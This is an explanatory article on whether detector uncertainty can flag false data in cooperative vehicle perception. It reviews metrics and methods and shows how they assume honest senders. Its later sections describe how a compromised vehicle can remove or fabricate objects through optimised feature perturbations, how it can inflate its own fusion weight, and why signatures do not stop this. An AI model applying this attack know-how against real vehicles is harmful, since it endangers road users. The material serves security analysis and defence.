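# Uncertainty as a credibility signal for shared perception in autonomous driving under attack

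## What is a credibility signal in shared vehicle perception?

Shared perception, also called collaborative or cooperative perception, is object detection that combines data from several vehicles or roadside units so that each vehicle can learn of objects its own sensors miss. The ego vehicle receives the shared data and acts on the result; its collaborators are the other vehicles and roadside units that send the data. A shared perception detector can attach an uncertainty score to each detection. The score is a credibility signal if it is reliably higher when the detection is wrong, including when an attacker caused the error.

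A car is waiting at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic, but a lorry facing it hides the oncoming lane. A second car, stopped on the side road, can see past the lorry and reports by radio that a vehicle is 70 m from the junction and approaching at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. The waiting car's own cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances as a cloud of points) detect nothing in that lane, so its only information about the approaching vehicle comes from the second car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, simulated a left turn of this kind in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They continuously removed the oncoming vehicle from the obstacle input of the car whose view was blocked, and the run ended in a collision.

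### What the vehicles share

Vehicles share data to detect distant objects as well as obstructed ones, because a distant object covers only a few camera pixels or returns only a few laser points. The survey *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods by the stage at which the data are combined. In early fusion, the second car sends its raw laser points, and the ego vehicle merges them with its own and runs one detector on the combined set. In intermediate fusion, the second car sends a feature map, a grid of numbers its neural network computed from the points, and the ego vehicle's network merges this grid with its own before producing any bounding boxes. In late fusion, each vehicle runs its own detector and sends a list of the resulting boxes.

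Early fusion keeps the most information but needs the most bandwidth. Late fusion uses the least bandwidth, and the 2023 survey described it as predominant in industry. The standards bodies SAE International and ETSI both define message formats for object lists. However, one vehicle's false or misplaced detections pass into the merged list. *PEARL* (2026), a proposal for vehicles with differing detectors, lists this problem among the limits of late fusion. Recent research mostly uses intermediate fusion. According to *SimBEV2X* (2026), which presents a simulated dataset, intermediate fusion performs better than the other two but assumes that all participants run an identical feature extractor.

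The kind of fusion also determines which vehicle computes the uncertainty. In late fusion, the sender can compute it with its own detector and include it in the message, but a dishonest sender could change it like any other field. In early and intermediate fusion, the ego vehicle's detector computes it from input that came partly from other senders, and nothing in the merged boxes shows which sender's data produced them. In their work on the left turn, Liu and colleagues decode each sender's features separately to recover this link in intermediate fusion.

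### What the detector puts out

A detection consists of a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score, which is the probability the detector assigns to the box containing an object of that class. Some detectors add a box uncertainty, which is the estimated spread of the box's position, expressed as a variance or covariance. In many designs, an extra output of the network predicts it. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-dimensional box by its centre, size, heading and velocity, and gives a separate variance to each of the three centre and three size values. For the car behind the lorry, the detector might output the class "car", a confidence of 0.93, a distance of 70 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m along the lane.

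Confidence concerns an object's class and box uncertainty concerns its position and size, so a detector can be sure of the class but unsure of the box. For example, if the laser reaches only the rear corner of a vehicle, the class may be clear while the length of the box is close to a guess. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) treats the two outputs separately because classification and localisation can each fail on their own.

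Researchers further distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) gives driving examples of both. A distant object with sparse laser returns or a camera image taken at night should produce high aleatoric uncertainty. A kind of object absent from the training data should produce high epistemic uncertainty. More training data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

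A false message need not be noisy or look unfamiliar to the network. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Collaborative Object Detection Under Adversarial Attacks*, raise this objection to earlier work that used uncertainty to spot manipulated images. That work assumed that manipulated inputs lie far from ordinary ones, but an attacker can mislead the model with an imperceptibly small change. There is therefore no general reason to expect either kind of uncertainty to rise because a sender lied, and whether it does has to be tested.

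### Accuracy, uncertainty and trust in the sender

Discussions of shared perception easily confuse a detection's accuracy, the detector's uncertainty about it, and the sender's trustworthiness. Accuracy is how closely the detected box matches the real object, or whether there is an object at all. A moving car can't measure this, because the true boxes are available only in test data, where a person or a simulator has supplied them. Uncertainty is the detector's estimate of its unknown error for one box at one moment. Trust applies to a sender and builds up over many reports.

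Each can be high while another is low. The second car at the junction may be honest and still place the oncoming vehicle 5 m too far back because only a few laser points returned. Or it may report nineteen objects correctly and give a false report of the twentieth, the one that matters for the turn, and still score 95% on the share of correct reports. To distinguish these cases, Liu and colleagues' trust estimator, SABER, separately estimates each sender's general reliability, whether each object exists, and each sender's record on each object.

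An attack can also lower an honest vehicle's trust score. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed physical objects that made honest vehicles disagree about the scene. The defence attributed the disagreement to a vehicle that had reported truthfully and whose messages nobody had tampered with. A vehicle's trust score is therefore only weak evidence of whether a given box is right or wrong.

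### What the signal has to do

The planner, the module that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, needs an estimate of how wrong a detection might be to choose a safe margin. The oncoming vehicle in the example reaches the junction in five seconds. Suppose the left turn takes four and a half seconds, and consider two detections with the same box and confidence score but different standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the arrival time is uncertain by less than a twentieth of a second, and there is just enough time to complete the turn. With a standard deviation of 7 m, and errors that follow a bell curve, there is about a one in six chance that the vehicle arrives before the turn is complete.

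Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, point out that overconfident wrong predictions lead to poor planning decisions, while underconfident correct ones leave usable information unused when a system merges data from its sensors. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, gives the example of a detector that confidently places a pedestrian on the pavement when the person is on the road. He also notes that most leading detectors at the time produced no uncertainty estimates for their bounding boxes.

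A useful signal must assign higher uncertainty to wrong detections than to correct ones, so that the planner can identify the less reliable detections. It must also be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often detections are correct. For example, about 80% of detections rated at 80% probability should be correct. Both properties must hold even when one of the inputs is false.

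Ranking and matching are independent. If two of ten boxes are wrong, a detector that gives every box an error probability of 20% matches the error rate exactly but doesn't help find the two wrong boxes. A detector that gives the wrong boxes 2% and the right ones 1% ranks them perfectly, but a planner using those figures as probabilities would estimate about one error in eighty boxes when the true rate is one in five.

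Staying reliable under false input is the hardest of these demands, because an attacker can choose the change that does the most damage. Detectors have trouble even with much milder changes. Beemelmanns and colleagues report that correction methods tuned on ordinary data fail once conditions shift, for instance in heavy rain or snow, and they warn that passing miscalibrated variances to other vehicles or to the planner raises the risk.

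The confidence score alone does not meet these requirements. It leaves out position, as the left turn shows. It is often badly calibrated even without an attack. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that detectors based on deep networks were miscalibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Attackers also commonly target the score. Huang and colleagues list the probability that a box contains an object, along with box location and class label, as the outputs that most attacks try to change. An attack that successfully adds a false car will tend to give it a high confidence score, because the detector discards boxes with low scores.

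The most serious gap concerns objects missing from the output. If someone deletes the oncoming car from the shared data, there is no box for it, so there is no confidence score or variance to rank. The planner needs a probability that the lane is empty, which ordinary detectors do not give. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive it from the confidence scores of two standard detectors. For test regions of one fixed size, the calibration error was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. A correction fitted to that size reduced the error to 0.0023, but on regions of other sizes, performance was roughly as poor as without the correction. Any measure that a detector attaches to individual boxes, including box uncertainty, has the same limit.

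### The usual scores

Scoring a detector requires a rule for which predicted boxes count as correct. The common rule sets a threshold on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Seen from above, a car measures about 4.5 by 1.8 m, so a predicted box of the right size that sits 1 m too far forward has an IoU of 0.64. That box is correct at a threshold of 0.5 but an error at 0.7, so the same signal can look good or bad depending on the threshold.

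Missing labels can also make correct detections count as wrong. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examined detections on the KITTI driving dataset that passed an uncertainty threshold but were counted as wrong. In one setting, 1,536 of these lay within the camera image, had an IoU of at most 0.1 with any labelled car, and did not overlap any labelled object of another class. Some may have been real but unlabelled cars, though the study did not measure how many.

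**Average precision (AP)** is the standard accuracy score. It goes through the detections from most to least confident, recording at each step the share of boxes so far that are correct and the share of real objects found. AP averages the first share over all levels of the second. It shows how much an attack damages detection, but not whether the signal gave any warning, because the predicted variances do not enter the calculation. Harakeh and Waslander trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used image detector, with different loss functions for its variance output. Two of the resulting versions had nearly the same AP, 37.24 and 37.32, but the calibration error of their box uncertainties was 0.0112 for one and 0.0051 for the other.

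**Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** does use the variance. For one box coordinate with true value *y*, predicted value *μ* and predicted standard deviation *σ*, and assuming a bell-shaped error, it is

NLL = (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²) + ½ log(2π*σ*²),

averaged over coordinates and boxes; lower is better. The first term grows when the error is large compared with the stated spread, and the second grows with the spread itself. Take an error of 0.2 m. A standard deviation of 0.2 m gives an NLL of −0.19. One five times too wide, 1 m, gives 0.94, and one five times too narrow, 0.04 m, gives 10.20. Overconfidence thus costs far more than excess caution. Harakeh and Waslander found a practical consequence: a detector can hold its NLL steady by giving wide spreads to all its boxes, whether or not they are well placed. NLL also mixes the quality of the boxes with that of the uncertainty, so a lower value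 after some defence may only mean that the boxes moved closer to the truth.

**Coverage** is the share of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval extending 1.64 standard deviations to either side of the prediction should contain the true value 90% of the time. Coverage directly tests whether stated error matches actual error, but very wide intervals can always achieve high coverage, so it should be reported with interval width. Because coverage is an average, a system can reach 90% overall while its intervals miss the true value every time for one tenth of the objects, and those could be the ones an attacker chose.

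An attacker can also add a fabricated car without changing NLL or coverage, because both scores need a true value to compare with, and a box around nothing has none. Researchers therefore usually compute them only on boxes they can match to real objects. Harakeh and Waslander tested nine detector variants, which each produced between 6,411 and 12,604 false positives on the standard validation images. They could not include any of these boxes in the box NLL and could examine only how wide the boxes' predicted spreads were. The matching rule also removes the largest errors on real objects. Beemelmanns and colleagues compute coverage only on boxes whose centre lies within 2 m of the centre of a true box, so a car displaced by 3 m is left out.

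**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and below 0.5 wrong detections tend to have the lower uncertainty. AUROC includes false positives, which NLL and coverage leave out, but not objects that the detector missed altogether. It depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so multiplying them all by a hundred would not change it, and a good AUROC is not evidence that they are calibrated.

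Huang and colleagues' framework, TUQCP, combines uncertainty estimation with training under attack. They write that higher uncertainty should ideally go with a higher probability of misdetection, which is the ranking requirement. They report AP, NLL and a divergence (KLD) whose formula differs from NLL's only by a constant. They don't report an AUROC or the coverage their intervals achieved in the test, so we can't tell from their results how well the uncertainty separates wrong boxes from right ones.

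### Ten boxes, two of them false

Suppose a detector outputs ten boxes, two of which are false. Their uncertainties, expressed as standard deviations, decrease from 1.0 m to 0.1 m in equal steps.

| Uncertainty (m) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | false | false | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |
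| Case B | right | right | right | false | right | right | false | right | right | right |

Two false boxes and eight right ones make sixteen pairs. In case A, the false box has the higher uncertainty in all sixteen, so AUROC is 1. In case B, the false box ranked fourth by uncertainty is above five right ones, and the false box ranked seventh is above three. The false box therefore has the higher uncertainty in eight of the sixteen pairs, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The average uncertainty is 0.55 m in both cases, so readers could not distinguish them from the average alone.

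In case A, the planner can set aside the two most uncertain boxes and keep eight correct ones. In case B, it would have to set aside seven boxes to remove both false ones, and five of those seven mark real objects.

AUROC can also hide an attack, because it averages over all errors. Suppose a scene has 200 boxes, including ten ordinary errors and one fabricated car. If the ten ordinary errors all have higher uncertainty than every correct box, and the fabricated car has the lowest uncertainty of all, AUROC is still 10/11, or 0.91. If the fabricated car is the only error counted, AUROC is 0. A test under attack therefore needs a separate figure for the boxes that the attacker caused.

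## How do shared detectors estimate uncertainty, and where do they assume honest inputs?

A detector can estimate its uncertainty by processing the same data several times with small changes to its network and measuring how much the results vary. It can also learn during training to predict the size of its errors. Work on shared perception mostly uses predicted errors, because they need only one pass through the network per frame.

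### Repeated passes

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps this on after training, so each pass over the same data gives a slightly different box. The spread of these boxes is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A deep ensemble gets a similar spread from several copies of the network, each trained from different random starting values.

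Dropout and ensembles both require repeated passes, which can take too long in a moving car. If one pass takes 50 ms, twenty in a row take a second, during which the oncoming vehicle in the junction example travels 14 m. Running the passes in parallel saves time but needs more hardware. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Collaborative Detection for Self-Driving*, Su, Li and colleagues (2022) rejected both methods for shared detection because of the computation required, and Huang and colleagues gave the same reason in designing TUQCP. Harakeh and Waslander also found that, in ordinary image detectors, an extra variance output scaled better than dropout or ensembles.

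### Direct modelling

Direct modelling is the usual single-pass method. Researchers take an existing detector, assume a probability distribution for each box coordinate, add an output that predicts the spread of that distribution, and train the modified detector. Most assume a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on the predicted coordinate. For one coordinate with true value *y*, predicted value *ŷ* and predicted standard deviation *σ*, the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, is

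L = (*y* − *ŷ*)² / (2*σ*²) + ½ log *σ*².

This is the earlier NLL formula without its constant. Su and colleagues derive it by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between a distribution with all its probability at the true coordinate and the predicted distribution.

Minimising the squared-error term alone would increase *σ* without limit, and the log term prevents this. For a single known error, the loss is lowest when *σ* equals the size of the error.

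The error on a new frame is unknown, so the detector can only learn the typical error on training inputs that look similar. Suppose three training cars, each about 70 m away with few laser returns, have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m. If the network can't distinguish them, it minimizes the total loss by giving all three a *σ* of 0.22 m, the root mean square of their errors. After training, any car with similar features will also get about 0.22 m. The training data has no labels for the correct uncertainty, so the variance output depends entirely on the errors that occurred in training.

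Direct modelling has weaknesses even on honest data. A network usually fits its training data more closely than new data, so it learns from errors smaller than those it will make in use, and its predicted spreads are too narrow. The loss can also slow the learning of box coordinates when *σ* is large, because its gradient with respect to a predicted coordinate is proportional to the error divided by *σ*². The same error produces a gradient one twenty-fifth as large at *σ* = 1 m as at *σ* = 0.2 m.

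The loss can also make spreads too wide, a weakness that Harakeh and Waslander found in NLL. They got narrower and better calibrated spreads by training with the energy score instead. This loss samples boxes from the predicted distribution and compares their average distance from the true box with their average distance from one another. TUQCP and two earlier methods by overlapping teams, Double-M and MOT-CUP, nevertheless train with the squared-error and log terms.

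### Double-M, step by step

The variance output is meant to capture only aleatoric uncertainty. Su and colleagues also wanted to include epistemic uncertainty without running the model repeatedly while driving, so they moved the repetition into training. Their method, Double-M, combines direct modelling with a moving-block bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples blocks of consecutive observations from a time series. They present it as the first attempt to estimate uncertainty in shared object detection.

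Double-M describes a box, seen from above, by its corners. For each corner, it predicts a position and a covariance matrix Σ̂, which gives the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates' errors vary together. It treats the corners as independent, an assumption that the survey *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023) singles out. The assumption fails when the detector misplaces a whole car, because all the corners then have the same error.

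Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the detector, including its covariance output, on all *K* training frames.
2. Form every possible block of *l* consecutive frames: frames 1 to *l*, frames 2 to *l* + 1, and so on.
3. Draw *K*/*l* blocks at random, rounded down, allowing repeats. Retrain the detector on this sample, starting from its current parameters.
4. Run the retrained detector on separate validation frames. For each corner, record the residual, which is the true position minus the predicted one.
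5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times and keep the last version of the network.

Drawing blocks preserves the order of neighbouring frames, which in driving data are strongly related. Su and colleagues then compute two constants from the validation frames. Σe is the covariance of all the residuals, and they use it for epistemic uncertainty. Σa is the mean of all the predicted covariances, and they use it for aleatoric uncertainty. On the road, the detector makes one pass, and the final covariance for each corner is

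Σ̄ = Σe + ½Σa + ½Σ̂.

Only Σ̂ depends on the current frame. Σe and Σa stay the same whether a car is 10 m or 70 m away, and whether the scene has two connected vehicles or five.

The labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are only approximate here. A residual on a validation frame contains sensor noise as well as model error, so adding Σa and Σ̂ to Σe counts some of the noise twice. This widens the final spread, which helps if direct modelling alone is overconfident. Su and colleagues do not derive the two weights of one half.

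The constants also can't help distinguish wrong boxes from right ones. For a single coordinate, halving Σ̂ and adding the same amount to every variance doesn't change how the boxes rank by variance, so AUROC stays the same. Double-M can improve the ranking only if retraining improves Σ̂ itself.

### Results on simulated traffic

Su and colleagues tested Double-M on V2X-Sim, a dataset generated with the CARLA simulator. The dataset has 80 scenes for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing, each with 100 lidar frames recorded over 20 seconds at an intersection. Two to five vehicles in each scene share data. The tests covered a detector that uses only one vehicle's data, an early-fusion detector that combines raw lidar points from the vehicles, and DiscoNet, an intermediate-fusion detector that learns how much weight to give each vehicle's features at each location. The table gives AP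 and NLL at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Uncertainty method | One vehicle: AP | One vehicle: NLL | DiscoNet: AP | DiscoNet: NLL | Raw data shared: AP | Raw data shared: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.50 | – | 66.60 | – | 69.76 | – |
| Direct modelling | 43.31 | 13.2 | 66.36 | 10.0 | 69.28 | 14.7 |
| Bootstrap only (Σe) | 46.64 | 28.1 | 67.10 | 13.8 | 70.41 | 23.0 |
| Double-M | 43.83 | 6.9 | 67.20 | 5.1 | 70.44 | 8.0 |

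Sharing features raised AP by about 20 points, from 46.5 for one vehicle to 66.6 for DiscoNet. Double-M raised DiscoNet's AP by a further 0.6 points but lowered the single vehicle's by 2.7. Direct modelling alone lowered the single vehicle's AP even more, while the bootstrap without a variance output did not lower it, so training the variance output probably caused the loss in accuracy.

The gain in NLL is larger. For DiscoNet, Double-M roughly halved NLL, from 10.0 with direct modelling to 5.1. The fourfold improvement in Su and colleagues' abstract is the drop from 28.1 with the bootstrap alone to 6.9 with Double-M, both on a single vehicle.

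An NLL of 5.1 still suggests overconfidence. If the coordinates are in metres and the stated spreads match the errors, a corner's NLL reaches 5.1 only when its spread is at least 3 m in each coordinate. Yet a 4.5 m car placed 1.5 m too far forward is already at the limit of the matching threshold. Some boxes must therefore have errors many times their stated spread, although every input was honest. The bootstrap result also suggests overconfidence. Its spread came from actual errors on the validation scenes, but its NLL for DiscoNet was 13.8, so the errors were probably larger in the ten test scenes than in the validation scenes.

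Su and colleagues show example scenes in which badly placed boxes have larger uncertainties. A credibility signal partly depends on ranking worse boxes as more uncertain, but they report no AUROC or similar figure for the whole test set, so this ranking remains unmeasured even for honest data.

### Passing the uncertainty to a tracker

A car uses a tracker to follow objects over time. *Collaborative Multi-Object Tracking with Conformal Uncertainty Propagation* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced MOT-CUP, which passes the estimated uncertainty of each detected box to the tracker. The detector learns a separate *σ* for each box variable by direct modelling. A conformal step then multiplies each *σ* by a factor computed from errors on the validation data.

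The tracker uses a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's position from its past motion and then corrects the prediction with the new detection. Such trackers usually assume the same measurement error for every detection, but MOT-CUP uses each detection's own spread. Suppose the filter predicts a car's position with a variance of 0.25 m², and the new detection is 1 m away. If the detection has a variance of 0.04 m², the filter moves its estimate by 1 m × 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86 m. If the detection has a variance of 1 m², the estimate moves by only 0.20 m. By the same rule, a false detection with a small spread would strongly influence the track.

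MOT-CUP also changes how the tracker matches detections to objects. Ordinary trackers often match boxes by their overlap and can lose a partly hidden car when its box is misplaced. MOT-CUP keeps overlap matching as a first round, then compares the remaining detections and tracks by negative log-likelihood (NLL), so a detection with a wide spread can match a track further away.

The gains were consistent but small. HOTA, a tracking score from 0 to 100 that combines detection, matching and localisation, rose from 41.80 to 42.49 with DiscoNet and a simple tracker called SORT. The Kalman filter change alone accounted for 0.43 of those 0.69 points. The NLL matching had no effect on its own and helped only after the conformal step had rescaled the spreads. For a detector using shared raw data, HOTA rose by 1.16 points in scenes with many hidden objects and by 0.74 points in other scenes. Tracking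 speed fell by an average of 13.2%.

The paper also compares single-pass and repeated-pass methods. For DiscoNet's detections in the SORT experiments, direct modelling alone had an NLL of 222. Adding dropout reduced it to 53, and adding an ensemble reduced it to 47. Adding the conformal step, which needs no extra passes, reduced it to 26. Adding dropout or an ensemble gave slightly worse results than direct modelling alone on CRPS, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the true value.

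Su and colleagues attribute the value of 222 to overfitting, but they write that direct modelling "overestimates" the uncertainty. The formula rules out overestimation, because the log term grows too slowly for any plausible spread to produce such a value by being too wide. The spreads must have been far too narrow, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' description of direct modelling as overconfident. The value also cannot be compared with the 10.0 in the Double-M experiments, because MOT-CUP represents boxes in a format suited to tracking instead of by their corners.

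### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods try to include epistemic uncertainty with less computation. *Efficient Collaborative Perception With Integrated Uncertainty Estimation via Evidence Regression* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents ER-CoPe, which estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty without repeated passes through the network. It models each box variable as a Gaussian and uses a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution to describe the uncertainty in that Gaussian's mean and variance.

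This distribution has four parameters, usually written γ, ν, α and β. The predicted coordinate is γ, the expected noise variance (aleatoric) is β/(α − 1), and the variance of the mean (epistemic) is β/(ν(α − 1)). With α = 3, β = 0.08 and ν = 4, for example, these variances are 0.04 m² and 0.01 m². ν works like a count of the observations that support the prediction, so an unfamiliar object should get a low ν and a high epistemic variance. Li and colleagues tested the method on two shared-perception datasets, OPV2V and V2X-Set. In their abstract, they present computational load and training stability as the problems to solve and do not mention false data.

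*CoDynTrust* (2025) keeps the repeated passes, combining Monte Carlo dropout with an output that predicts the log variance of each box centre. Its "trust" value concerns timing mismatches between data from different vehicles, so a low value means the shared features may be out of date.

*Hyper-V2X* (Jagtap, Sadashivaiah and Festag, 2026) uses camera images for segmentation, which means labelling each cell of a map seen from above. A hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network, produces a probability distribution over the weights of the final layers. Hyper-V2X draws ten sets of weights from this distribution and estimates uncertainty from how much the ten resulting maps differ. The dropout version used for comparison needed twenty passes.

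In the results Jagtap and colleagues report, Hyper-V2X improves on dropout in only one of the three measures of uncertainty quality for which they claim an improvement. Its calibration error was 0.0140, against 0.0168 for the best dropout setting. However, its negative log-likelihood was higher, at 0.505 against 0.463, and so was its Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better for all three.

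*UECP* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty at an earlier stage, to weight each vehicle's features. Each vehicle computes a map that gives every cell an uncertainty *U* between 0 and 1, and the network learns to assign high values where there are few laser points. The vehicle sends this map with its features, and the ego vehicle combines the features by weighting each sender in a cell in proportion to 1 − *U*. Replacing confidence scores with these maps in Where2comm, an existing detector, raised its AP at an IoU of 0.7 from 48.9 to 54.7 on DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded in real traffic.

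This design lets a sender influence its own weight. Suppose the ego vehicle has *U* = 0.5 in some cell and a collaborator with hardly any laser points there has *U* = 0.9. The collaborator's weight is 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 17%. If it falsely reports *U* = 0, its weight rises to 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 67%. UECP adds the combined features to the ego vehicle's own, which somewhat limits other senders' influence. Yang and colleagues tested UECP's robustness to position errors and to delays of up to half a second, but not to false maps or features.

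### Where the methods assume honest senders

Huang and colleagues write in their TUQCP paper that earlier uncertainty methods "typically assume that the input data are trustworthy", which leaves those methods vulnerable to attack. Their criticism extends to the Double-M and MOT-CUP papers, which TUQCP co-author Fei Miao also co-wrote.

Neither of those papers states the assumption or discusses dishonest senders. In the Double-M paper, Su and colleagues cite three works on adversarial attacks, but only to show that a slightly wrong detection can change how a car drives. Jagtap and colleagues cite TUQCP and test only how uncertainty responds when vehicles compress their data.

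The assumption of honest inputs first enters through the training data. In V2X-Sim, every shared message comes from a simulated sensor that works as intended, so the variance output learns from errors with causes such as distance, sparse laser returns and hidden surfaces. The bootstrap doesn't add other causes, because it only repeats or omits blocks of the same honest frames.

The assumption of honest inputs also enters through quantities that stay fixed after training. Σe, Σa and the factors in MOT-CUP's conformal step all summarise errors on honest validation frames, and none of them can change when a collaborator starts sending false data. Developers could compute them from attacked data instead, but the values would then reflect the attacks they chose and would also widen the spreads on honest data.

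Σ̂ is therefore the only part of Double-M's formula that can react to the input. In DiscoNet, as in intermediate fusion generally, the outputs for class, position and variance all use the same fused features, to which every sender contributes. Huang and colleagues do the same in TUQCP, where the variance output has the same structure as the position output and runs in parallel with it. A sender that alters its features can therefore change both the box and its predicted variance at once.

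If the altered features make the fused data resemble data from a clearly visible car 2 m further down the road, the detector should output a box in the wrong place with a small spread, because such features came with small errors in training. The altered features could also resemble those of a distant or half-hidden car, which would increase the spread. Tests on clean data can't show which case is more common.

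Hyper-V2X uses a hypernetwork to generate the weights of the layers that process the fused features. The hypernetwork takes the average of those features over the whole map as input, so a dishonest sender can influence the weights as well as the features.

Estimating uncertainty from repeated dropout passes or an ensemble also assumes honest inputs. With dropout, every pass processes the same altered features. The members of an ensemble also share their input and usually their training data, so they may agree on a false box. They might disagree more if the attacker tuned the change to only one of them, but an attacker who knows the whole ensemble could tune it to all of them.

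### A 2 m shift in one coordinate

A single coordinate, such as the oncoming car's distance along its lane, can illustrate the limits of the fixed terms. Suppose the validation data gave Σe = 0.09 m² and Σa = 0.04 m², and the variance output gives Σ̂ = 0.04 m² for this car. Double-M's total variance is 0.09 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.13 m², or a standard deviation of 0.36 m.

The second car now alters its features so that the ego vehicle places the oncoming car 2 m further from the junction than it is, while Σ̂ stays the same. The error is about 5.5 standard deviations. A planner that applied the Gaussian assumption literally would assign an error this large a probability of about 1 in 30 million per box.

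An interval of three spreads would reach the true position only if the spread were 0.67 m, which means a total variance of 0.44 m². The constants contribute 0.11 m², so ½Σ̂ would have to contribute the other 0.33 m², and Σ̂ would have to rise from 0.04 to 0.67 m², about 17-fold. The table compares this with direct modelling and with the bootstrap alone, using the same numbers.

| Method | Spread before the attack | Size of the 2 m error | Growth in Σ̂ needed |
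|---|---|---|---|
| Direct modelling (Σ̂) | 0.20 m | 10 spreads | 11-fold |
| Bootstrap only (Σe) | 0.30 m | 6.7 spreads | cannot respond |
| Double-M | 0.36 m | 5.5 spreads | 17-fold |

Double-M starts with the widest interval, and its constants keep the spread at 0.33 m or more even if an attacker drives Σ̂ to zero. However, because the formula halves Σ̂, the variance output has to grow more than in direct modelling before the interval includes the true value.

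A 17-fold increase in variance is only about a fourfold increase in standard deviation, from 0.2 to 0.8 m. A detector might reasonably predict a standard deviation of 0.8 m for a distant car with few laser returns, so the required value is not necessarily extreme. The detector would predict it here only if the altered features resembled training inputs on which its errors were about that large.

The usual NLL figure would leave this error out because it covers only boxes that meet the matching threshold of 0.5 IoU. A correctly sized box around a 4.5 m car has an IoU of only 0.38 after a 2 m shift along the lane.

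## What can one dishonest vehicle do to the others' detections?

In the 2 m example, the second car belongs to the network and has valid credentials, but sends false features. Most research on attacks against shared perception assumes such an insider. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) assume the attacker physically controls at least one participating vehicle, including its software and hardware. The attacker can manipulate the sensors, alter the programs that process their data, and send anything over the network, but can't break the encryption between vehicles or change what others send. Zhang and colleagues also assume that some nearby vehicles are honest, because they consider it too impractical and expensive to control every vehicle around a victim on a busy road.

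Other threat models change these limits. In the SABER paper, Liu and colleagues assume a single attacker, who may also lie about which areas the compromised vehicle can see. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the attacker compromise all but one vehicle. They also do not assume that the ego vehicle's own features are sound, because someone could inject false signals into its lidar.

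### Why a valid signature is not enough

Before a vehicle sends a message, it can compute a digital signature from the contents and its secret key. The receiver checks the signature against the sender's certificate. A successful check shows that the holder of the key sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the message describes the road accurately.

Compromised software can delete the oncoming car before the vehicle assembles and signs its message, so the false message will carry a valid signature. Zhang and colleagues point out that the security standards for vehicle communication protect data only once the sender has put them into a protocol message. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) likewise conclude in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* that their attack works regardless of how the channel authenticates its users.

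Signatures stop outsiders from posing as participants, and they identify who sent a report once it is found to be false. They should also expose changes made in transit. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists an attacker on the sender's communication link among the threats that signing cannot prevent, but that is true only if the attacker reaches the data before the sender signs them.

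Secure hardware that isolates the perception software from the rest of the computer would be a stronger barrier. Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it as difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as timing. It also wouldn't protect the sensors, so an attacker could still present them with a false scene for the isolated software to process.

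### How an attacker computes false features

What the attacker must do depends on the kind of fusion. In late fusion, the attacker adds a box to its list of detections or leaves one out. In early fusion, the attacker's false laser points must have a plausible density and cast plausible shadows, or a simple check will reject them. In intermediate fusion, the shared feature map is hard for a person to interpret, so attackers use optimisation to find suitable changes.

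The result of such a search is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail. Let *F*₁ to *F*ₙ be the honest feature maps of *n* vehicles, *a* the attacker, and *D* the detections that the ego vehicle produces from all of them. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves

max L( *D*(*F*₁, …, *F*ₐ + *δ*, …, *F*ₙ), *D*(*F*₁, …, *F*ₙ) ), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ Δ.

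L measures how far the detections after the attack differ from those before it, and Δ limits the size of the change. Yu and colleagues state the general objective in nearly this form, but they sum over all boxes and allow for several compromised vehicles. For a removal attack, the attacker chooses an L that grows as the detector's score for a real object falls, and for a spoofing attack, one that grows as the score for an object in an empty place rises.

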